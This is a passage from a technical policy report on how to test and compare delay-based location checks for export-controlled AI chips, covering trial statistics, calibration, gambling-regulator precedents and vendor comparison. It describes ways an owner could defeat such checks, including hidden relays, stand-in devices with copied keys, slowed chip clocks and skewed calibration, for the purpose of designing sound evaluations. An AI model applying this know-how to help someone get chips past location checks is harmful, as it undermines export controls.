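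If the verifier clears chips only by distance bounds, it should accept none of these attempts. Added delay can't shrink a distance bound, so even one acceptance is a failure, not bad luck. The program probably relies on a location estimate somewhere in its decision if that happens.

In half of the runs, the test team should also slow the chip's replies from the first day and remove the delay after the verifier has set its limits. A system that learns what is normal from the owner's replies may fail this test even if it passes all the others.

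The stand-in step has three versions. In the first, the test team disconnects the chip and leaves its host running. In the second, the team installs another chip of the same model with a different key. In the third, the other chip has the same key. The manufacturer can load one test key into two devices, so nobody has to extract a key from a chip. The verifier should refuse the first two every time.

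The location check will accept the third if it relies only on timing and signatures, so repeating that trial 300 times would add little. The test should instead measure whether anything else, such as a fingerprint of the chip's hardware, detects the exchange. If nothing does, the certificate should state that the results hold only while the key stays in the chip.

For the false landmark, the evaluator again uses recorded checks. The program replaces one landmark's time with a shorter one, recalculates the decision, and repeats this for every other landmark. With 40 landmarks and ten false times for each, each check needs 400 recalculations, which a computer can do quickly. Choosing landmarks at random would be too lenient, because a smuggler would attack the most useful one. The evaluator should also test falsely long times, to find out how many chips that are where their owners say they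 are would be refused because of one broken landmark.

### Three results to publish

The false rejection rate needs a separate value for each site:

false rejection rate at site s = honest checks refused at s / all honest checks at s

An average failure rate isn't enough because it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of 5% could mean that every chip fails one check in twenty, which retries would mostly solve, or that one site in twenty fails every check, which its owner can do nothing about.

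The false acceptance rate is a curve, with one value for each attack and displacement:

false acceptance rate for attack a at displacement x = displaced checks accepted / all checks with that attack and displacement

The evaluator can use this curve to find the shortest displacement that the check reliably catches. This is the smallest tested displacement such that the false acceptance rate, there and at every larger tested displacement, is below a stated limit with 95% confidence.

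The 5G CATS simulation shows how this works, with relay length in place of displacement. The verifier accepted 1.2% of rounds at 250 km and none at 300 km. The shortest relay reliably caught is therefore 300 km with a limit of 1% and 250 km with a limit of 2%, so the length is meaningful only when reported with the limit.

The evaluator shouldn't choose the limit. The ISO/IEC positioning standard deliberately sets no minimum requirements because the same test can serve many uses. In its example, a coal mine regulator might require operators to locate miners to within 5 m in normal operation but only to within 100 m after an explosion. Similarly, a regulator could apply the same curve to both Melbourne and Gdansk and find the result good enough for only one of them.

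Each attack needs its own curve because the worse system can score higher on an average over attacks. The ISO/IEC biometrics standard gives an example with ten kinds of fake. One system always detects nine kinds and never detects the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will get in every time. The standard therefore rates the first system as worse in a security analysis, unless something else can keep attackers from using that kind.

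The same standard summarizes results as the error rate for the most successful kind of fake within a given "attack potential", a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The three classes of chip owner could serve as levels of attack potential. A certificate would then state, for each class, the highest false acceptance rate among the attacks that such an owner could carry out.

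### How many trials?

A verifier that refuses all 300 relayed checks in a test could still have a false acceptance rate above zero. If the trials are independent and the rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that chance is 4.9%, and it is smaller for higher rates. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

As a general rule, if an event never occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. With 3,000 trials and no acceptances, the limit is 0.1%.

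One acceptance in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. With one acceptance, the test would need about 475 trials to show a rate below 1%. The evaluator has to choose the number of trials in advance, because a bad system can pass if someone keeps adding trials until the result looks good.

Three hundred trials spread over ten sites can support a claim about the average site, but with only 30 trials per site, the upper limit on the acceptance rate at any one site is about 10%. Since a smuggler will look for the weakest site, the evaluator needs 300 trials at each site for every attack and distance. For one attack, five sites and ten relay lengths require 15,000 checks, which take about 50 hours if each check takes a minute and all sites work in parallel. With 3,000 trials for each combination, the test takes three weeks. A faster plan is to run 300 trials at every length and 3,000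 only at the lengths where acceptances have stopped.

The trials also have to be independent, which is much harder to achieve. Checks a minute apart share the same route, the same traffic and often the same fault. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each session and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten sessions of 30 trials and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.9%. Spreading the trials over many days reduces the correlation and only takes more time.

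In the 5G CATS simulation, for example, the verifier refused all 20,000 rounds run with a 300 km relay. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the acceptance rate for further rounds in the same simulated cells. But there were only 20 cells. If some cells are easier to fool than others, up to 14% of all cells could be of the easier kind, even though none of these 20 produced an acceptance.

### Setting limits on separate data

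The verifier's time limit has to be set with different measurements from the ones used to test it. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 honest replies and sets the limit at the slowest. None of these replies exceeds the limit, so the false rejection rate appears to be zero. By the same rule of 3/n, the rate for later replies could be as high as 0.3%, even if the network doesn't change. The 5G CATS simulation has the same weakness.

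Attack data can mislead in the same way. If a developer adjusts a system until it rejects all 300 recorded relays, those relays are no longer evidence of whether it would reject a new one.

A sound test therefore has three periods. In the first, the developer calibrates the system. In the second, the test team practises its attacks and the developer may respond. The developer then hands the software and all its settings to the evaluator, who allows no further changes. The published results come from the third period, which should cover different weeks and some sites the developer has not seen. The trial period that CSET recommends would be a good time to run the test.

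Calibration also needs protection from an owner who slows the replies while the verifier is learning which delays are normal. Distance bounds mostly avoid this problem, because the distance to the border, the maximum signal speed and the chip's shortest turnaround time don't have to come from the owner.

The evaluator should measure the shortest turnaround time in its own tests. It should buy the chips through ordinary dealers, so that nobody can supply specially prepared ones, and try to make them reply as fast as possible with different hosts and network cards. The vendor shouldn't make the final decision on this number, because a generous allowance means fewer complaints from its customers. The certified third party that CSET wants could take the measurements or commission a laboratory to do so.

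If a system uses past measurements to convert delay into distance, calibrating it between landmarks prevents the chip's owner from influencing most of the measurement. This calibration doesn't cover the last stretch between the internet provider and the chip, where the owner controls the equipment. The evaluator could compare each site with others that have similar connections, and ask for an explanation if one is consistently 3 ms slower.

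### Attacks that nobody tried

The confidence limits apply only to the attack used in the trials. A verifier that refused 3,000 relayed replies might still accept every reply from a stand-in device with a copied key. Random sampling works for honest replies because network congestion will probably be similar from day to day. An attacker, however, doesn't choose methods at random and will keep using one that works.

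According to the ISO/IEC biometrics standard, an error rate above zero proves only that an attack can work. A tester could make tens of thousands of different fake fingers from known materials, and the error rates for one set don't apply to the next. They may not even apply to the same material in another laboratory, because a more experienced tester may succeed more often with it.

Results from relay tests should generalise better than results from tests with fake fingers. A relay can consist of fibre, radio towers or satellites, but the verifier measures only the added delay, unless the system also uses other evidence. The test team can set that delay precisely, and another laboratory can repeat it. The physical limit on signal speed also applies to relays that nobody has built yet. Stand-ins have no such common measure, so testing them is much more like testing fake fingers.

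Testers must therefore adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. If the list of attacks is fixed, every developer will soon have prepared for it. A fixed list can also miss the best attack, as the 2010 experiment did by leaving out early replies. The test team should have the system's documentation, time to practice on the working system and permission to invent new attacks. It should also have a fixed budget that matches the attacker class, so that if it fails to break the system, readers know how much it could spend.

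The borrowed standards differ on whether the test team should see the source code. The positioning standard prefers "black-box" tests, in which the tester doesn't rely on knowing how the system works, although the tester should know how its sensors can fail. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a smuggler may have years to study a chip and its software, while the test team has weeks. Giving the team the code partly makes up for the difference.

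### What gambling regulators already require

Online gambling has the closest existing equivalent of a spoofing test. Several US states allow bets only from people inside the state, and some players elsewhere try to fake their location. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 243.00* requires an approved independent laboratory to certify the location service, "including applicable field testing", before it is deployed. It also shortens the interval between location checks from 20 minutes to five within a mile of the border.

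The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Geolocation* has more detailed requirements on fraud. The system must detect and block proxies, fake-location apps, virtual machines and remote desktop programs, and its methods for doing so must be verifiable down to the source code. The margin of error around a player's position may not reach the state line or a buffer zone beside it. The same principle applies to a distance bound that must exclude China.

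These rules are a useful model for who should test, when and with what access, but they are less useful for deciding what counts as a pass. Pennsylvania's standard sets no maximum false acceptance rate, so a system can comply even if nobody has measured how often it is fooled. The tricks it lists are also meant for phones and home computers, which report their positions from several data sources. A data-centre chip in a timing check has no satellite receiver to deceive, and its owner may have millions of dollars at stake rather than a bet.

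In June 2026 the testing company GLI (2026) published a draft revision of its standard for betting systems. Massachusetts has adopted an older version of the standard. The draft adds a section on location checks that covers detecting spoofing and proxies. The draft also separates technical requirements, which a laboratory can certify, from an operator's internal procedures, which an auditor can inspect. Chip location checks need the same division, because a laboratory can measure how often the verifier accepts a relay, but only an auditor can find out whether anybody follows up when a chip stops replying.

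Gambling rules also treat certification as temporary. Pennsylvania requires updates at least every three months and regular reviews of whether the system still detects new kinds of fraud. Under the GLI draft, a change-management programme can determine how much a laboratory must retest after a modification. The ISO/IEC biometrics standard warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. In a location check, a firmware update could shorten the fastest turnaround, so the laboratory should repeat at least that measurement after every update.

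## How can systems that vendors build differently be compared?

Two vendors can each report that their system detects every relay longer than 300 km, even if one system is far better than the other. One vendor may have reached that figure by rejecting 5% of honest chips, or by testing in a city with many landmarks. The table lists the design choices that make such raw results hard to compare.

| Design choice | Options | Effect on the raw results |
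|---|---|---|
| What signs the reply | The AI chip or the host computer | A host may reply sooner, but the time then applies to the host |
| What starts the exchange | A landmark or the chip | If the chip also does the timing, the verifier has to trust the chip's clock |
| Landmarks | The vendor's own or shared ones | A dense network gives good results even with a mediocre chip |
| Link | Internet cable or radio | A radio cell may hold replies for a fixed slot, which absorbs part of a relay's delay |
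| Type of result | Location estimate or distance bound | An estimate has a typical error, a bound has a radius |
| Frequency | At start-up, daily or every few minutes | More checks mean more false alarms and more chances to cheat |
| Missed check | Ignored, counted or followed by a lockout | Ignoring missed checks lowers the false rejection rate |

Where the signing happens matters less for newer products that combine the host processor and the AI chip because, as IAPS points out, the owner can't move one far from the other.

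### Who starts the exchange?

If exporters or end users start the check, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, they can choose a time when network traffic is light. This makes false rejections rarer but also gives a smuggler time to prepare. In IAPS' later proposal, the chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the claimed location. The landmarks still measure the round-trip times, so these can be compared with times from a system in which a landmark makes the first contact.

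Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that does the timing itself, possibly without telling the landmark which chip it is. It could then sign a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area" and keep the measurement private. Owners might like this, but an evaluator who sees only a yes or a no can't tell how close the decision was. The evaluator also has to test whether the owner can fool the system by slowing the chip's clock, an attack that landmark-timed systems don't face. A clock that runs 10% slow records a 20 ms round trip as 18 ms, which shortens the distance bound by 300 km at the speed of light in a vacuum.

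Some systems don't measure the distance to a landmark. Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a technique in which neighbouring systems ping one another to detect when one of them leaves. This can support a claim that the chips have stayed together, but an owner could move the whole group, so the technique doesn't belong in a comparison of systems meant to show that a chip is not in China.

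### Comparing outcomes

An evaluator can compare systems that support the same claim while largely ignoring how they work. The evaluator tests every system at the same sites, against teams with the same resources, and sets each system's limit so that the same share of honest checks fails. The evaluator then measures how far away a displaced chip can be and still pass.

Testers should have the same budget and the same amount of time to attack each system. Using an identical list of attacks would be unfair, because $500,000 might be best spent on private fibre against one system and on extracting keys against another. It also helps to have two teams test the systems in opposite order, since a team that has just broken one system knows more when it starts on the next.

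### Retuning the limits

A vendor's default time limit reflects how many false alarms it thinks its customers will accept. Suppose vendor A sets a strict limit and vendor B a generous one. The hidden relay distances below are for glass fibre.

| | False rejection rate at the default limit | Hidden relay distance at the default limit | Hidden relay distance at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 250 km | 400 km |
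| System B | 0.01% | 450 km | 50 km |

With the default limits, system A seems better by 200 km. When both limits are set to reject 0.1% of honest replies, system B is better by 350 km. Nearly all of B's replies arrive within half a millisecond of the fastest, but about one in a thousand is later, sometimes by several milliseconds. Vendor B had set its default limit high enough to accept almost all of these late replies too.

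An evaluator who has the raw round-trip times can retune a system without running new trials. The evaluator finds the time limit at which 0.1% of honest checks fail, applies it to the recorded attacks and counts how many pass. The evaluator can't do this if a vendor shares only pass or fail results, so vendors should have to provide the raw times to take part. For a system based on location estimates, the evaluator instead adjusts the permitted distance between the estimate and the declared site.

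Comparing systems that clear chips by distance bounds takes more care, because their limit depends on where the border is. In normal use, a verifier that raised the limit to avoid failing honest customers might clear chips on the forbidden side. In a comparison, the evaluator can still raise the limit until 99.9% of honest checks pass, then find how far away a chip could be at that limit. If that distance is 600 km, the system could suit a site 1,000 km from the border but not one 300 km away.

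### The same period and the same consequences

The rate at which systems wrongly refuse honest chips also has to be matched over the same period, rather than per check. At 0.1% per check, a system that checks every hour wrongly refuses an honest chip almost nine times a year, while one that checks once a day does so about once every three years.

Systems can be compared more fairly on one decision per chip per day, however many checks each system makes. If a system makes 24 checks a day and refuses a chip when any of them fails, each check may refuse only about 0.004% of honest chips to keep the daily rate of refusing them at 0.1%. If one success is enough to clear the chip, each check may refuse 75% of honest chips, assuming that failures are independent. Such a system can use a very tight delay limit, but a displaced chip also gets 24 chances a day to pass. In either case, a day without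 any reply should count as a refusal.

If a system checks location only at start-up, the evaluator should set the common rate per start-up instead of per daily decision, and report how long a relay has to run. According to Newsroom America, the toughest option in the Chip Security Act would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. Checking then is sensible because an owner has to switch a chip off to move it. But the owner also knows exactly when the check will come, and may need a relay for only a few minutes.

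A false rejection rate of 0.1% may be fine if a rejection only leads to a phone call. IAPS suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has validated the system. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. If that licence depended on a location check, every false rejection would stop a chip whose claimed location was correct.

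A regulator would then want a much lower rate. At 0.01%, a chip checked by system B could be 450 km from its claimed location without being detected, instead of 50 km, so system B's advantage over system A could disappear. The evaluator should therefore publish the comparison at several rates.

### A relay and a stolen key

Systems A and B also identify the chip differently. In system A, the host signs the reply, but the reply must contain a physical fingerprint that the AI chip computes from the challenge. In system B, circuits in the AI chip's package sign the reply, and the verifier relies on their key alone. We assume that nobody can imitate A's fingerprint and that computing it takes well under a millisecond, although Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds.

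The test team tries nine relay lengths: 25, 50, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 km. With both limits set to a false rejection rate of 0.1%, system A accepts relays of up to 300 km and rejects the longer ones. System B accepts only the 25 and 50 km relays.

The team then receives a copy of each signing key and puts it in a stand-in at the approved site. Against system B, the stand-in answers on its own and passes wherever the real chip is. Against system A, the stand-in can sign but can't compute the fingerprint, so it has to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the reply. This makes the attack a relay again, and it fails once the real chip is 500 km away.

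| Attack | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relay over glass fibre | Caught from 500 km | Caught from 100 km |
| Stand-in with a copied key | Caught from 500 km | Not caught at any distance |

Suppose a laboratory gives each system a single score by averaging, over both attacks, the share of tested distances at which the system catches the attack. System A catches each attack at three of the nine distances, so it scores 33%. System B catches relays at seven of the nine distances but never catches stand-ins, so it scores 39%. System B gets the higher score even though a smuggler with a copied key could run System B's chips anywhere in the world.

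The score also depends on which attacks the laboratory includes. If the laboratory adds a relay at vacuum speed over the same nine distances, system B's score rises to 52% and system A's falls to 30%, although neither system has changed.

System A does well against copied keys only because the fingerprint is inside the timed reply. If the verifier requested the fingerprint afterwards, the host could stay at the approved site and sign the timed reply alone. System A would then fail at every distance, even if the owner hadn't stolen a key. A buyer couldn't tell whether the fingerprint was inside the timed reply from a data sheet that listed "host signature and hardware fingerprint".

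### A pass mark on the worst result

Since each attack has its own result, the pass mark should apply to the worst one. For example, at a site 800 km from the nearest restricted border, with a landmark next door, System A passes because it catches both attacks at distances of 500 km or more. If the owner has a link at vacuum speed, that distance rises to 750 km, which is still short of the border. System B fails there because of the copied key. At a site 200 km from the border, both systems fail.

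If the evaluator left the copied key out of the test, system B would pass at both sites. The choice between the systems therefore depends largely on how hard it is to extract B's key. Tee and Happel mention focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools for this, and note that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access.

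Suppose extracting a key costs $100,000 per chip. A smuggler would be unlikely to pay that to hide a chip worth $37,500, but a government that badly wanted the chip might. Extraction would be worth paying for at $5,000 per chip, or even at $1 million if one theft exposed thousands of keys. The evaluator should include the copied key for every class of owner that could afford it, and state the assumed cost on the certificate. If there is no good estimate of that cost, system A is the safer choice wherever 500 km is precise enough.

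### Is it the chip or the network?

A vendor with ordinary chips can outperform one with excellent chips if it has many more landmarks. Alpay and Alpay's distance bounds for the V100 and the B200 differed almost fourfold because of the landmarks, so the difference is not evidence that a B200 is easier to locate.

An evaluator can separate the effect of a vendor's chip from that of its landmark network by testing every chip on one reference network and every landmark network with one reference device. The reference network could be a few landmarks in a laboratory, connected by cables of known length. Each vendor's chip and host connect to the same socket, so any difference in reply times comes from the vendor's equipment. The reference device could be a small computer that signs every challenge in a known and almost constant time. The evaluator takes it from site to site, and each vendor's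 landmarks time its replies.

The evaluator can use these results to calculate a limit for an untested combination of chip and landmarks. Suppose that 99.95% of a chip's replies on the reference network arrive within 0.5 ms of its fastest, and that 99.95% of the reference device's replies at a particular site reach another vendor's landmarks within 3 ms of the fastest. With that chip and those landmarks, the chip and the network should each exceed their figure in at most 0.05% of checks. At least 99.9% of honest replies should therefore arrive within 3.5 ms of the fastest possible one, even if the chip and the network tend to be slow at the same moments.

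With a tolerance of 3.5 ms, a relay of up to 350 km in glass fibre can go undetected. A perfectly regular chip would reduce this distance only to 300 km. Keeping the original chip but cutting network variation from 3 ms to 1 ms would reduce it to 150 km, so the buyer in this example would gain more by spending on landmarks than on a more regular chip.

The calculation fails if the chip and the network change each other's delays. In a radio cell that releases replies at fixed intervals, a faster chip may just wait longer for the same slot. The evaluator should treat such a cell as part of the device, connect the reference network behind it, and test the combination with real relay delays.

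A vendor's landmarks may also be unable to time a reference device, because the device holds none of the vendor's keys. The vendor could register the device as if it were one of its own chips, or all vendors could agree on a common format for challenges and replies. A common format would also let them share landmarks. Two manufacturers that each rented 500 landmarks, at $25,000 per landmark per year, would together spend $25 million a year, compared with $12.5 million for one shared network.

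### When laboratories disagree

If one laboratory tests system A and another tests system B, a difference in the results may come from the laboratories rather than the systems. To check for this, the laboratories can all test the same devices before they certify anything. Suppose three laboratories measure the shortest added delay that system A reliably detects, and find 4.1, 4.2 and 4.6 ms. The spread of 0.5 ms corresponds to 50 km of glass fibre. A vendor's claim to beat a competitor by 30 km would then mean very little, but the 350 km gap between A and B would be too large for differences between laboratories to explain.

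Results for stand-ins depend much more on the testers' skill than results for relays do, so they should not be averaged. If one team out of three gets a stand-in accepted, the system is vulnerable, however competent the other two teams were. The successful team should show the others its method so they can confirm the result and add the attack to their own tests.

The organiser can also send every laboratory a device with a deliberate flaw, such as a signing key that the host can read. A laboratory that misses the flaw isn't ready to certify devices. Without this check, vendors could choose the most lenient laboratory. Avellar and Grunewald note that the United States has no accreditation system for third-party export auditors, and BIS would need a similar system for testing laboratories.

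### CSET's criteria and trial period

CSET judged location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

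These criteria can help choose between kinds of method, but they are too coarse for choosing between two ping-based systems. System A is more secure against a copied key and system B is more secure against a relay, so a single yes or no under "secure" would hide the most important difference between them.

Under CSET's proposal, companies would choose their own method during the trial period. BIS could then mandate the approach it considers most suitable or leave the choice open. In the interview, Feldgoise limited the initial choice to methods that meet all four criteria, and CSET thinks only two do.

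Without a common test, BIS would end the trial with company reports that it couldn't compare. It should announce the test sites, the false rejection rate and the attackers' budget at the start, and require companies to keep their raw round-trip times.

CSET wants a certified third party to run both the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. This would make it easier to compare vendors' systems, since one operator could time every vendor's chips from the same landmarks during normal use. But someone who broke into this operator's servers could affect the checks on every vendor's chips.

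Someone also has to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET would make a single entity responsible for this, even if the chip changes hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Without such a record, a chip could pass a check against an old address after its new owner had declared a different one.

### Should BIS mandate one design?

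A single mandated design would make results from different vendors much easier to compare. Test teams could spend their whole budget on one system, and smugglers couldn't look for the chips with the weakest check. Vendors also couldn't compete for customers by offering a more lenient check.

But a flaw in that design would expose every controlled chip at once. If systems A and B are both in use, A's chips stay protected even if someone finds a cheap way to copy B's keys. The technology is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term, but finds that hardware-integrated versions with strong tamper resistance still need research and development. A rule written now would probably have to be based on the software version, and vendors would then have less reason to develop a better one.

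Data centres also differ. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, defends the Act's flexible options partly because periodic on-site audits would accommodate data centres with no outside network connection. These sites can't respond to a landmark on the internet, whatever chips they use.

BIS would do better to mandate a result than a single design. It could require each system to catch every attack within a stated budget and from a stated distance, at a stated false rejection rate. It could also prescribe the format of the challenge and reply, so that any landmark can time any chip, and leave the rest of the design to the vendor. Testing would cost more than with a single design, because each system would need its own team and its own attacks. With only a handful of chip vendors, the extra cost is reasonable because it avoids making every chip depend on the same key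 storage.
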